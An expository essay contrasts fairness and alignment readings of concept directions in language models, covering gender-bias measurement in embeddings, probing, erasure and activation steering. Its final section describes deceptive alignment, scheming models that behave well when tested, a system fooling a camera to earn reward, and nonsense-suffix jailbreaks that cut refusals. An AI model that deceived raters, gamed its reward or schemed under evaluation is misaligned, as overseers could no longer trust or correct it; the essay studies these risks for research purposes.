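# How fairness researchers and alignment researchers read the same interpretability findings

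## Directions inside a language model and the two communities that study them

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained AI model. Much of it concerns language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, and researchers have found that some concepts correspond, at least roughly, to directions in the space of those lists. These concepts include a person's gender or race, whether a film review is favourable, and whether a statement is true.

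Two research communities have published on these directions and interpreted them differently. Fairness researchers, who study how AI systems harm or disadvantage social groups, have mostly read such findings as evidence of social harm. Alignment researchers, who study whether capable AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, have mostly treated a direction as a way to see and change what a model is doing. Both interpretations are based on the same simple vector arithmetic.

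### Embeddings and activations

A language model's basic task is to predict tokens, which are words or pieces of words, from the surrounding text. It starts by looking up each token in a table that has one row of numbers, called an embedding, for every token in the vocabulary. Before the current generation of models, researchers often trained such tables separately, based on which words appear near each other in large bodies of text, and called the rows word embeddings. The word embedding for "bank" is the same whether the sentence is about a river or a loan.

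Modern models then pass each token's list through dozens of layers. Each layer mixes in information from other tokens and adds its output to a running total. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares this running total to a highway that carries information through the network. An activation is the list of numbers that the model computes at one layer for one piece of text. The activations for "bank" soon differ between the river sentence and the loan sentence. This matters for bias because a direction in activations may concern a particular nurse in a particular sentence, while a direction in word embeddings can only concern the word "nurse" in general.

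A list of three numbers can be treated as a point in ordinary space, or as an arrow (a vector) from the origin to that point. A language model's activations have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but the same geometry applies.

The idea that a concept might be a direction owes much to arithmetic on word embeddings. Subtracting the embedding of "queen" from that of "king" gives a result close to "man" minus "woman", so roughly the same gender vector separates the male and female words in both pairs. Bolukbasi and colleagues built their 2016 study of gender bias in word embeddings on this kind of regularity. The pattern is real but inconsistent. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) note in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that GloVe, a widely used set of word embeddings, reportedly solved 75% of analogies of the form "a is to b as c is to what?" but less than 30% on a larger and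 more varied test.

### A concept as a direction

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) offers the picture of a panel of sliders: as the model processes a text, the activation moves some distance along each of many directions at once. To find the slider for a given concept, researchers most simply compare averages. They collect texts that have the concept and texts that lack it, record the activations at one layer, and subtract one average from the other. For n matched pairs of texts the formula is

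d = (1/n) × Σ [a(x⁺) − a(x⁻)]

where a(x⁺) is the activation for the text with the concept and a(x⁻) the activation for its partner without it. Dividing d by its own length gives a direction g of length one. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, built their pairs from multiple-choice questions. Both members of a pair contained the same question, and only the answer letter at the end differed, so whatever the two had in common cancelled out in the subtraction.

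Suppose a model's activations have just three numbers. Its average activation is (1, 3, 2) for sentences about women and (−2, −1, 2) for sentences about men. The difference is (3, 4, 0), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives the gender direction g = (0.6, 0.8, 0). The third number of g is 0 because the two averages have the same third number.

A new sentence has the activation v = (1, 2, 3). Its projection on g, or how far it lies along that direction, is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 + 0 × 3 = 2.2. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats this number as an approximate measure of how strongly the concept is present. The averages for women and men project to 3 and −2, with a midpoint of 0.5, so a sentence at 2.2 is well on the women's side.

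The strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, that every concept a network uses is a direction, is false. Lee and colleagues list counterexamples, including the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. The weak form, that some concepts are directions, has plenty of support but is hard to refute, because its defenders can always treat a concept that isn't a direction as an exception. Lee and colleagues therefore want every such claim tied to a particular model, layer, concept and set of texts.

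Their demand matters because the way researchers describe a concept affects what they find. In a model trained on the board game Othello, classifiers scored between 62% and 75% when they looked for black and white stones in the activations. The same kind of classifier reached 99% when it looked for "my stone" and "your stone", because the model held the information under that description. Lee and colleagues point out that one well-known study of a linear gender concept looked at turning "king" into "queen", while another looked at gender bias in sentences such as one about asking a nurse a question. Two papers on "the gender direction" may therefore not be about the same thing. Barez and colleagues also warn that a direction which successfully controls a behaviour may be one of several representations of that behaviour.

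Unlike the averaging method, sparse autoencoders do not need labelled texts. Researchers train a second network to rebuild each activation from a few components, chosen from a set typically 16 to 128 times as large as the number of entries in the activation. Each component corresponds to a direction, known as a sparse autoencoder feature, and researchers then have to work out what it stands for by looking at the texts that activate it. They use this method partly because single neurons, the individual units of a network, often respond to several unrelated things, although Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that most neurons can be understood directly.

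### Reading, erasing and steering

A probe is a simple classifier trained on activations to predict some property of the text or of the model's answer. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the products and checks whether the total passes a threshold. With g as the weights and 0.5 as the threshold, the sentence at 2.2 is classified as "woman". In practice, training sets the weights, which need not match the difference in averages. Researchers tend to keep probes simple because a more powerful classifier may predict the property from features that the network never uses (Belinkov, *Probing Classifiers*, 2021).

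Besides reading a direction, one can change an activation along it. The table shows what three such changes do to v.

| Operation | Calculation | New activation | New projection on g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasing | v − 2.2g | (−0.32, 0.24, 3) | 0 |
| Moving to the midpoint | v − 2.2g + 0.5g | (−0.02, 0.64, 3) | 0.5 |
| Steering by +2 | v + 2g | (2.2, 3.6, 3) | 4.2 |

Erasure means changing activations so that a given class of classifier can no longer predict the concept from them. In the example, it removes the whole component along g, so every sentence projects to zero. The probe then classifies every sentence as "man", because zero is below the threshold of 0.5. Removing a component makes it neutral only when the midpoint between the groups is zero. The second row of the table corrects for a nonzero midpoint.

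In real models, removing one direction may not be enough to hide a property. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained a probe, removed the directions it found, trained another on what remained, and repeated this until no linear probe did appreciably better than always guessing the most common label. They had to remove 36 directions to hide whether a word begins a phrase, and 585 to hide its detailed part of speech. Even then, the guarantee covers only linear probes, and a more flexible classifier might still recover the property.

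Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs, so the later layers work from the altered values. Panickssery and colleagues steered Meta's Llama 2 models on behaviours such as corrigibility (here, consenting to changes that developers want to make to the model). In the 13-billion-parameter version, adding the corrigibility direction raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45.

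Steering adds a push whose size is fixed in advance, regardless of how much of the behaviour is already present. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) identifies this as a weakness. In the toy model, adding 2g moves the new sentence from 2.2 to 4.2, beyond the average for women, but moves the average sentence about a man from −2 to 0, still short of the midpoint.

### Readable, used and harmful

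Suppose that v is the activation for a job applicant's CV, and that the model's task is to score applicants. If a probe recovers the applicant's gender from v, the information is readable, but the model may not use it. Testing that requires changing the activation, for instance by moving it to the midpoint, and seeing whether the score changes. Even if it does, showing harm also requires evidence of how the scores affect people, such as whether women get fewer interviews than men with the same qualifications. Most disputes between the two communities are about one of these steps, and it is easy to mistake evidence for one step for evidence for the next.

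In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) give good evidence that a model can contain readable information it does not use. They trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences, so that tense could not help with the task. When they then probed one typical model for tense, the probe was right 82.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 82.9% for a model trained on the same amount of ordinary data. Much of the information came from the word embeddings. In a further comparison on the ordinary task, the same type of model scored 82.5% with pretrained embeddings and 61.4% when its embeddings started out random.

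Elazar and colleagues tested use directly, in Google's language model BERT. Their probe identified the start of a phrase 85% of the time, where always guessing the commoner label would have scored 59%. Yet when they erased this information, BERT's accuracy at predicting words stayed at 94%. Detailed part of speech was another story. Erasing it cut accuracy from 94% to 12%, while removing the same number of random directions cut it only to 56%. So grammar mattered a good deal to the predictions, though a fair part of the damage came from taking out so many directions at all. (BERT could see the word it was predicting in these tests. With the word masked, erasing phrase starts still made a difference of less than one percentage point.)

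*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compared the erasure procedure of Elazar and colleagues with two newer ones and found it less precise. In two of three cases, removing random directions hurt the model more than the targeted removal did, which should not happen if the damage comes from losing the targeted information. This casts more doubt on findings that a model uses a property than on findings that it does not. Erasing too much can make an unused property look important, but if performance stays intact even then, the computation after the erasure probably did not need the removed information. The model could still have used that information earlier, as Elazar and colleagues suggest for phrase boundaries, or in a form that linear erasure misses.

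Measurements inside a model cannot settle whether its use of a concept such as gender causes harm. A system translating an English sentence about a female doctor into French has to use gender to get the grammar right, and this harms no one. A model can also disadvantage women without using gender. A CV screener might mark down every applicant with a career break and never represent gender in any form that a probe could find, but it would still disadvantage women if they take more career breaks.

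### Who studies directions, and what they fear

Fairness researchers publish mainly at venues devoted to the ethics of computing and in research on bias in language processing. They distinguish two kinds of harm. Allocational harm occurs when a system distributes jobs, loans or care unequally between groups, as when a CV screener passes over qualified women. Representational harm occurs when a system depicts a group in a demeaning or stereotyped way, as when a story generator makes every nurse a woman and every surgeon a man. Representational harm can occur without anyone losing a job, which makes it harder to separate what is "readable" in a model from what is "harmful". If a model's internal geometry places "nurse" near the female end of a gender direction, one can argue that the model already contains the stereotype, or that the stereotype depicts nobody until it reaches the output.

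For alignment researchers, deception and loss of control are among the main worries. Barez and colleagues give the standard reason for looking inside a model, which is that behavioural training and testing are not robust to deceptive alignment, where a model behaves well while its developers are checking and pursues other ends when they are not. The seven behaviours that Panickssery and colleagues steered are examples of what this community looks for. They include corrigibility, survival instinct, coordination with other AIs and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and none of the seven concerns a social group.

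The two communities do overlap. Zhang and colleagues put work on "Fairness and Bias" under the heading "Improve Alignment", beside work on safety. Templeton and colleagues reported that one technique found features in Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet that concern both communities. Lee and colleagues list gender bias, sycophancy and deception together among those features.

Many of the people whose experiments matter here belong to neither camp. They come from academic language-processing interpretability, whose history Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) tell in *Mechanistic?*. By 2016 researchers in this field were publishing analyses of what neural networks had learned about linguistic structure, and in 2018 they held the first BlackboxNLP workshop, which became one of the most popular at the field's conferences. The group linked to alignment arrived later and mostly from outside language processing,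 often drawn by the argument that language models pose an existential risk. Until mid-2023 it shared most of its work on blogs and forums such as LessWrong. By then, Saphra and Wiegreffe argue, the methods of the two groups were hard to tell apart, and they sort lead authors by professional network instead. (Their history concerns these two groups. It does not treat fairness researchers as a community of their own.)

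The probing and erasure experiments on tense and parts of speech came out of the academic tradition and study grammar, not discrimination or deception. Some of the researchers who ran them have also worked on safety. Yanai Elazar, who led the work on BERT, and Naomi Saphra both co-wrote the 2026 safety survey by Barez and colleagues. It is therefore safer to use "fairness" and "alignment" as names for ways of reading a result than as labels for the people who produced it.

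## The fairness reading: a gender direction as evidence of harm

The best-known case for reading a gender direction as evidence of harm concerns word embeddings, an older method that gives each word a single fixed list of numbers. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) studied a popular set trained on Google News articles, with 300 numbers per word. They called such embeddings "blatantly sexist" and noted that researchers were already applying them to web search and to software that processes CVs, so a stereotype in one set could appear in many products.

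### One direction from ten word pairs

The simplest way to get a gender direction is to subtract the embedding of "he" from that of "she". A single pair is unreliable because words have other uses. "Man" can mean humanity or serve as a verb, and "grandfather", unlike "grandmother", is also a verb, as in grandfathering a regulation. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore used ten pairs: she–he, her–his, woman–man, Mary–John, herself–himself, daughter–son, mother–father, gal–guy, girl–boy and female–male.

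They first checked the pairs against people's judgments. American crowd workers listed words that are female or male by definition, such as "waitress", and words that are female or male by stereotype, such as "sewing" or "football". The researchers then classified each word by which member of a pair was closer to it. The result matched the gender the workers had in mind 75% to 93% of the time, depending on the pair and the list.

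Next they took the difference between the two words in each pair and ran a principal component analysis on the ten resulting vectors. This finds the directions along which the vectors vary most. A single direction accounted for most of the variation, whereas ten unrelated vectors would spread it fairly evenly over several directions. They scaled that direction to length one and used it as their gender direction g.

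To measure how far words that ought to be neutral lean along g, they defined direct bias as

DirectBias = (1/|N|) × Σ |cos(w, g)|^c

where N is the set of supposedly neutral words, |N| is their number, and cos(w, g) is the cosine of the angle between a word's embedding and g. Because the embeddings also have length one, this cosine is simply the word's projection on g. The exponent c sets the strictness. With c = 0 any lean at all counts as full bias, and with c = 1 each word counts in proportion to its lean. For 327 occupations and c = 1, the result was 0.08.

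Bolukbasi and colleagues took this as confirmation that many occupation words have a substantial gender component. On its own, though, the number is small. A cosine of 0.08 corresponds to an angle of about 85 degrees, so an occupation with the average score is nearly perpendicular to g. Pairs of random directions in 300 dimensions would average about 0.046.

The order of the occupations is better evidence than the average. When the researchers projected them on the she–he difference, homemaker, nurse, receptionist and librarian were at the female end, and maestro, skipper, philosopher and captain were at the male end. Ten crowd workers also rated each occupation as stereotypically female, stereotypically male or neutral. Their ratings agreed moderately with the projections, with a rank correlation of 0.51 (0 means no relation and 1 means the same order). The order was also much the same in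 GloVe embeddings trained on web pages (a correlation of 0.81), so it is not specific to news writing.

"Male nurse" is several times more common in text than "female nurse", presumably because writers tend not to mention gender when it is the expected one. A simple count would therefore make "nurse" a male word, but its embedding lies on the female side. The embedding's gender association therefore reflects more than a simple count of which words appear together.

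Gender can also affect how close two neutral words are to each other. In the news embeddings, "receptionist" is much closer to "softball" than to "football". When Bolukbasi and colleagues removed the gender component from the vectors for "receptionist" and "softball" and rescaled them, the similarity between the two words fell by 67%. They called this indirect bias. Deleting "he", "she" and every other gendered word from the table would not remove it.

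### A lost opportunity, in theory

None of this yet shows that anyone is worse off, but Bolukbasi and colleagues used a web search example to explain how someone could be. Suppose someone is looking for a computer science PhD student at Carnegie Mellon University, whose directory had 127 student pages that differed only in the name. Embeddings can improve such a search, because they place "graduate research assistant" near "phd student". But they also place computing terms closer to male names than to female ones, so the search engine would rank John's page above an otherwise identical page for Mary. Fewer people would find Mary's page, and the gender gap in computer science would widen a little.

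The researchers call the example hypothetical, and they did not test a search engine. They showed that gender can be read from the embeddings and that it aligns with stereotypes, then described how a system might use it and whom that would hurt. But the mechanism is specific enough to test by swapping the names on two pages and checking whether the ranking changes.

They argue that even a flattering association can do harm. They draw on psychological research on benevolent sexism, in which people credit women with pleasant traits such as helpfulness. If, as a result, "attractive" lies closer to women's names and "professional" lies further away, a system that ranks candidates by "professional" will disadvantage women. They therefore want neutral words to have no gender association, whether or not the stereotype is insulting.

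### Neutralize and equalize

Before using the direction to edit the embeddings, Bolukbasi and colleagues had to decide which words could keep their gender. Starting from dictionary definitions, they picked 218 words that are gendered by meaning, such as "brother", and trained a classifier to extend the list to 6,449 of the table's 3 million words and phrases. They treated everything else as neutral. They acknowledged that the choice is subjective and should ideally depend on the application.

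Neutralizing removes the gender component from each neutral word and rescales what remains to length one:

w_new = (w − (w · g)g) / |w − (w · g)g|

This erases one direction from selected words only. It leaves "babysit" with no component along g, but "babysit" can still be closer to "grandmother" than to "grandfather", because those two words differ in ways other than gender.

Equalizing deals with such pairs. It averages the two words and removes the gender component from the average, which leaves a shared vector ν. It then places the two words at equal distances on either side of ν, one towards each end of g:

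ν ± √(1 − |ν|²) × g

The square root keeps both word vectors at length one. In the invented example below, the first of each vector's three numbers is the gender component, which is positive for female, and similarity is the cosine between two vectors.

| | babysit | grandmother | grandfather | Similarity of babysit to grandmother | Similarity of babysit to grandfather |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
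| Original | (0.6, 0.48, 0.64) | (0.36, 0.8, 0.48) | (−0.36, 0.8, −0.48) | 0.91 | −0.14 |
| After neutralizing | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | unchanged | unchanged | 0.86 | 0.10 |
| After equalizing | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | (−0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.48 | 0.48 |

The procedure has to place the words on opposite sides of ν because both words in a pair can lean toward the same gender. In the news embeddings, "female" and "male" both have a positive (female) component, perhaps because of phrases such as "male nurse". If the procedure only rescaled them, they would land on the same point and the embeddings would lose the difference between them.

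To test the result, the researchers had a program generate the 150 best analogies of the form "she is to x as he is to y", before and after the edit. At least five of ten crowd workers judged 29 of the original 150 to be stereotyped, or 19%. After the edit the share was 6%. The number of analogies that workers found appropriate, such as "queen" and "king", stayed about the same, and so did scores on three standard tests of embedding quality. (A milder version of the method, which trades some of the bias reduction for keeping the original distances, removed less of the stereotyping.)

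The fall from 19% to 6% is partly a result of how the program scores word pairs. It looks for pairs whose difference points the same way as "she" minus "he". Two neutralized words no longer differ along g, so a pair such as "nurse" and "surgeon" can hardly score well, regardless of what else the embeddings still contain. The title of a 2019 paper by Gonen and Goldberg says that debiasing methods "cover up" systematic gender biases without removing them.

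Bolukbasi and colleagues addressed the objection that embeddings only reflect society, so we should debias society instead. They replied that computer systems increasingly rely on embeddings, and that less biased ones might help in a small way to reduce bias in society. At the very least, they argued, machine learning should not amplify that bias. They also considered that a gender association might sometimes be a useful statistic, but recommended erring on the side of neutrality because the risk of amplifying discrimination is greater. Their reply is modest, and it depends on embeddings actually amplifying bias, which the search example illustrates but does not measure.

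### Human bias, labour statistics and meaning

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, independently reached a similar finding by adapting psychology's Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people pair concepts. Most people are quicker to group flowers with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones than to do the reverse, and psychologists treat the difference in speed as a measure of association. Caliskan and colleagues replaced speed with the cosine between two embeddings.

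Their Word Embedding Association Test takes two sets of target words, X and Y (say, male and female names), and two sets of attribute words, A and B (career words and family words). For each target word w it computes

s(w) = (average cosine of w with the words in A) − (average cosine of w with the words in B)

The effect size is the average s over X minus the average s over Y, divided by the standard deviation of s over all the target words. To check whether the difference could be due to chance, one splits the target words into two equal groups in every possible way and counts how often the difference is larger than for the original groups.

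| Targets and attributes | Effect in people | Effect in GloVe embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers and insects; pleasant and unpleasant | 1.35 | 1.50 |
| European American and African American names; pleasant and unpleasant | 1.17 | 1.41 |
| Male and female names; career and family | 0.72 | 1.81 |
| Mathematics and arts; male and female terms | 0.82 | 1.06 |
| Science and arts; male and female terms | 1.47 | 1.24 |

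By convention, an effect of 0.8 is large. Caliskan and colleagues warned against comparing the numbers in the two columns directly, because the "subjects" in their test are words, not people. The direction of each association does match, and they reproduced every human result they tried. With embeddings trained on Google News, all but one of their tests again gave a significant result. The effect sizes deserve less trust. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) cites a proof by Ethayarajh and colleagues that the test systematically overestimates bias.

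They also tested names from a well-known hiring experiment in which economists sent employers nearly 5,000 identical CVs under different names. Applicants with European American names were 50% more likely to be offered an interview than those with African American names. In the embeddings, the European American names were also closer to pleasant words. This connects the geometry to a real allocational harm more closely than the search example does, but human recruiters rejected the applicants without using an embedding.

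Labour statistics complicate this reading. Across 50 occupations, how strongly the occupation's name was associated with women had a correlation of 0.90 with the percentage of American workers in that occupation in 2015 who were women. So the numbers that encode the stereotype also encode who held those jobs. When told that the team had just proved prejudices true, Bryson (2017) answered that they had only shown that some biases reflect historical reality, and that others have no such basis. For example, people associate good things with the right hand far more easily than with the left, although for centuries hardly anyone in Europe has believed that the left side is bad.

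If the same numbers encode both stereotypes and facts, removing the stereotypes may also remove the facts. Caliskan and colleagues made this argument much more strongly in their August 2016 draft than in the published paper. In the draft, they wrote that "bias is meaning" and expressed scepticism about debiasing embeddings. They argued that a screening tool should not use gender associations to judge applicants, but that a historian would need those same associations to infer from old job advertisements whether men or women did the work. They also asked who should decide what counts as prejudice, since this changes over time and differs between cultures. They proposed leaving the representation alone and changing how the system acts on it, much as people can learn not to act on their implicit biases.

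Narayanan repeated the slogan that month in a blog post, *Language necessarily contains human biases*, and the language-processing researcher Hal Daumé III objected in the comments. Daumé wrote that "doctor" may be correlated with "male", but maleness is not part of the word's meaning. He added that if the team defined meaning to include such correlations, their claim was true by definition. Bryson conceded that it might be going too far to say that all bias is meaning, but maintained that a word's meaning is the set of expectations people have about its use.

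Both the slogan and the view that debiasing destroys meaning appear in the draft, but not in the published *Science* article. The article treats bias in general as prior information, which any intelligent system needs. It calls biases "stereotyped" when they come from aspects of culture known to lead to harmful behaviour, and calls actions based on them "prejudiced". It describes the work of Bolukbasi and colleagues as complementary, with the one reservation that an algebraic definition may not be possible for every type of bias. It also recommends explicit rules of acceptable behaviour.

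The benchmark results also count against the draft's stronger claim that fighting prejudice in the representation would necessarily hurt meaning and accuracy. Bolukbasi and colleagues' scores on word similarity and analogies hardly changed. But those tests don't measure how well an embedding reflects the share of nurses who are women, and an embedding with a neutral "nurse" would presumably reflect it less accurately.

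The historian Ben Schmidt, who had published a simpler method for removing gender from embeddings in 2015, saw a practical problem with the sceptics' position. In *Language is biased. What should engineers do?*, Schmidt (2016) argued that telling engineers to consult ethicists before changing embeddings would amount to telling them to do nothing, and that they don't need an ethicist to see that a job-recommendation engine needs debiasing. He also suggested that the two teams might mainly disagree about timing, since one wanted to debias embeddings before distributing them and the other wanted to do so when somebody uses them. Even so, someone has to choose the new associations. Bryson (2016) asked whether technology companies should be setting norms for language at all, and the subjective list of gendered words does not resolve that question.

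### The dispute over analogies

The famous analogy in the title of Bolukbasi and colleagues' paper is the weakest part of their evidence. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, examined the standard code for solving such analogies. Given "man is to doctor as woman is to X", the code computes a target point and returns the nearest word, but it excludes the three words in the question. It therefore cannot return "doctor", arguably the unbiased answer. When Nissim and colleagues allowed those words, the two most common formulas returned "doctor" for this question and "computer programmer" for the one in the title.

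Bolukbasi and colleagues devised a different formula, which searches for pairs of words whose difference resembles "she" minus "he". It cannot produce "doctor" twice either, because a word minus itself is zero. (The analogy in the title came from one of the standard formulas, not this one.) The results also depend on settings that have no obvious right value. With their vocabulary of 50,000 words, the woman's counterpart to "doctor" was "midwife" at their chosen limit on the distance between the two words, "nurse" at a slightly lower limit and "doctors" at one lower still. With 100,000 words, it was "gynecologist". That may be a stereotype about doctors, or it may just reflect the fact that gynaecologists treat women.

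Nissim and colleagues also describe how easily researchers find what they are looking for. Another team reported the analogy "black is to criminal as caucasian is to police" after accidentally running the query the wrong way round. The embeddings had produced "caucasian is to criminal as black is to police". The team corrected the mistake in later versions of its paper.

Still, an answer of "doctor" does not show that the embeddings are fair, because the formula may only be repeating a word from the question. When Nissim and colleagues allowed the question's own words as answers, the most common formula's accuracy on a standard set of analogies fell from 74% to 21%, mostly because it returned one of those words. For example, it would complete "man is to king as woman is to" with "king".

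This criticism does not affect most of the fairness reading. The direct bias measure, the ordering of occupations and the association test do not use analogies. Nissim and colleagues also agree that embeddings encode human biases and that the problem deserves attention. The 19% and 6% figures do depend on the analogy program. They are comparable in that the same program ran before and after the edit, but neither measures how much bias the embeddings contain.

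### Who is harmed, and how?

Fairness researchers also raised a more fundamental objection. In *Language (Technology) is Power*, Blodgett, Barocas, Daumé and Wallach (2020) read 146 papers on bias in language processing, 54 of them about embeddings, and found that most did not explain which system behaviour was harmful, to whom, in what way and why. Thirty papers gave allocational harm as a motivation, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it.

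Blodgett and colleagues quote Bolukbasi and colleagues as an example of a common pattern. Researchers find a stereotype, which is a representational harm, and then justify their work by pointing to a later allocational harm that nobody has measured, usually in CV screening. Blodgett and colleagues consider this a mistake even if the later harm is real, because it implies that a stereotype matters only when it keeps someone from getting a job. They argue that language helps to maintain social hierarchies, so a demeaning or stereotyped depiction is harmful in its own right.

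Blodgett and colleagues give a fuller account in their discussion of African-American English. Software that detects abusive language tends to score tweets in this variety as more offensive. Some researchers had already explained that, as a result, people may come to see the variety more negatively, platforms may remove more of its speakers' posts, and speakers may have to change how they write. Blodgett and colleagues add that many people still regard the variety as bad English, and that this harms its speakers at school, in court and when looking for housing. They therefore see the scores as more than a matter of uneven accuracy.

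One defence of Bolukbasi and colleagues is that an embedding is a component of other systems. As they noted, it involves no particular individuals or decision, so there is nothing yet to allocate. They also said, in the search example, who might lose out and how. But this defence makes the harm depend on the application, so someone has to study the application.

Treating representational harm as sufficient avoids that problem but raises another, because hardly anyone looks at an embedding. The case for harm is easier to make when the association reaches a reader. Caliskan and colleagues found that Google Translate turned two Turkish sentences with a gender-neutral pronoun into "He is a doctor. She is a nurse." In the draft they reported that the gender association of an occupation's embedding almost perfectly predicted which pronoun would appear. The translation depicts doctors as men even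 if nobody is refused a job because of it.

Blodgett and colleagues' criticism applies less to the association test, which they credit with a proper grounding in social psychology, something they found to be rare. That grounding gives the test a documented human bias to compare against, but it does not show who is harmed when an embedding reproduces that bias.

### A direction with two ends

Each pair that defines g has a female word and a male word, so the direction has only a female end and a male end. Dev, Monajatipoor and colleagues surveyed non-binary people about the harms of language technology that treats gender this way (*Harms of Gender Exclusivity and Challenges in Non-Binary Representation in Language Technologies*, 2021). The researchers describe a cycle in which society's failure to recognise non-binary people carries over into datasets and models, and the resulting technology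 perpetuates it. According to *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2021), models have consistently performed worse on non-binary pronouns than on "he" and "she".

Direct bias measures how far a word such as "nurse" leans towards one end of the gender direction g. An embedding could score zero and still poorly represent people who are neither men nor women. Neutralizing makes "nurse" equally close to "she" and "he" but does not account for other pronouns, so a method meant to reduce representational harm can build in a different one.

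Bolukbasi and colleagues stated that they were studying female–male bias specifically, but their algorithm accepts sets of more than two words and more than one direction, so it is not mathematically limited to a binary. Finding words to represent other genders is harder, because most uses of "they" in ordinary text are plural and the singular "they" has no embedding of its own. Kai-Wei Chang co-wrote both the 2016 paper and the criticism by Dev and colleagues.

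### Removal, audits, better data and not deploying

Researchers still use the geometry of gender in this way. In *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models*, Guilbeault and Desikan (2026) measured the gender association of about 100,000 English words and phrases in 12 language models, both older embeddings and recent generative systems. More abstract terms tended to have more male associations. The correlation between maleness and concreteness averaged only −0.17, but it was negative in all 12 models. They also found that language models gave more male-leaning free associations to abstract words.

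A pattern that broad is hard to remove by editing a list of words. Bolukbasi and colleagues could say that "nurse" and "programmer" should be neutral, and they recommended using their debiased embeddings as widely as possible. It is much less clear what a neutral version of every abstract noun would be, or who would benefit from it. Removal suits cases where people already agree which association is wrong and which words show it.

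Audits require less agreement in advance. *What are the biases in my word embedding?* (2018) presents a method that searches an embedding for biased associations that nobody specified beforehand, and crowd workers confirmed that the associations it found largely matched human stereotypes. The researchers also ran it on the debiased embeddings of Bolukbasi and colleagues, reasoning that finding nothing would be some evidence that the bias was gone. But *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* points out that researchers have usually tested models for gender bias only after release, when the models may already have done harm.

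Better training data would address the problem earlier still. Caliskan and colleagues suggested in their draft that developers use the association test to choose training text with as little prejudice as possible. The survey recommends text with more inclusive pronouns, which might also improve how embeddings represent non-binary people.

Blodgett and colleagues go further, arguing that collecting new datasets and training better models assumes the system should exist and leaves that decision to the technologists who build it. They want the affected communities to have a say in whether to build it. On that view, a gender direction in a CV screener may be a reason either to edit the screener or not to screen CVs by machine at all.

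## The alignment reading: a direction as a way to see and change what a model does

Bolukbasi and colleagues could ask ten crowd workers whether an analogy was a stereotype. Alignment researchers worry about cases where no crowd worker, and perhaps no expert, can tell whether a model's answer is honest. They hope that directions inside the model will help in those cases.

### Two models that pass the same tests

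Developers train chatbots partly on human ratings, which makes highly rated answers more likely. Suppose this training could produce either of two models. Model A gives true answers, and model B gives answers that a careful rater would believe. As long as raters can tell true from false, A and B give the same answers and earn the same ratings. They differ only where raters can't tell, for example on whether a very long program contains a hidden flaw, and there B earns higher ratings. More tests of the same kind would not expose B, because the people marking them would miss the same errors.

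Alignment researchers often illustrate the problem with an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The owner rewards the system whenever a camera shows the diamond in its place. The system can earn the reward by stopping thieves or by putting a photograph in front of the camera. A system that fools the camera presumably has to represent the camera and what it shows, which a system that stops thieves has much less need to do. The two would then differ internally, even though the owner sees the same picture from both. Researchers call the task of extracting this internal information "eliciting latent knowledge".

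Deceptive alignment raises the same difficulty. Redwood Research's *Behavioral red-teaming is unlikely to produce clear, strong evidence* considers a developer who tries to provoke a model into misbehaving to find out whether it is scheming, or hiding its aims so that it can pursue them later. The developer could mistakenly release a schemer or hold back a harmless model. If the model writes code plainly meant to create a security hole, it has exposed itself as a schemer. Good behavior is much weaker evidence that the model is harmless, since a schemer would try to behave well too.

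*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) concludes that nobody can fully establish alignment without interpretability, because alignment concerns what a model optimises for. The argument is convincing about the limits of behavioural evidence, but only experiments can settle whether anyone can read the difference between A and B from their activations.

### From symptom to instrument

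Fairness researchers see a gender direction with "nurse" at one end as a symptom of a problem with the data, and perhaps with the system that learned from it. Alignment researchers mostly expect a model to have directions for unpleasant things, because a model cannot predict the next word of a crime novel well without some representation of lying. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) therefore distinguish between knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying. They think finding such a representation should not change how dangerous we think a model is, and they would rather know when it is active.

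An overseer can therefore use a direction to monitor a model. If the model approves a program while its activations are far towards the dishonest end of an honesty direction, the overseer gets a warning that isn't in the answer. The overseer can also shift the activations towards the honest end and see whether the answer changes.

A direction can predict a concept accurately but have little effect on what the model writes. In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) compared several ways of finding a direction for utility, roughly how good or bad a situation is for the person in it. Logistic regression, a standard way to train a linear probe, gave the direction that best told better situations from worse ones, but adding or subtracting that direction hardly changed the model's output. They therefore recommend checking whether a direction predicts the concept, whether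 pushing along it changes behaviour, whether removing it hurts performance, and whether putting it back restores performance.

Their work on jailbreaks gives the best support for looking inside a model. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse, and one type adds a string of nonsense to the request. With such a string attached, the chatbot Vicuna refused only 16% of harmful requests, but a direction for harmfulness still separated harmful from harmless requests with over 90% accuracy. So the model still contained the information that a request was harmful, although its behaviour no longer reflected it.

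Zou and colleagues then used the same direction to change the behaviour. Ordinary steering would have pushed every request towards "harmful". They instead pushed each activation further in whichever direction it already leaned:

R′ = R + sign(R · v) × v

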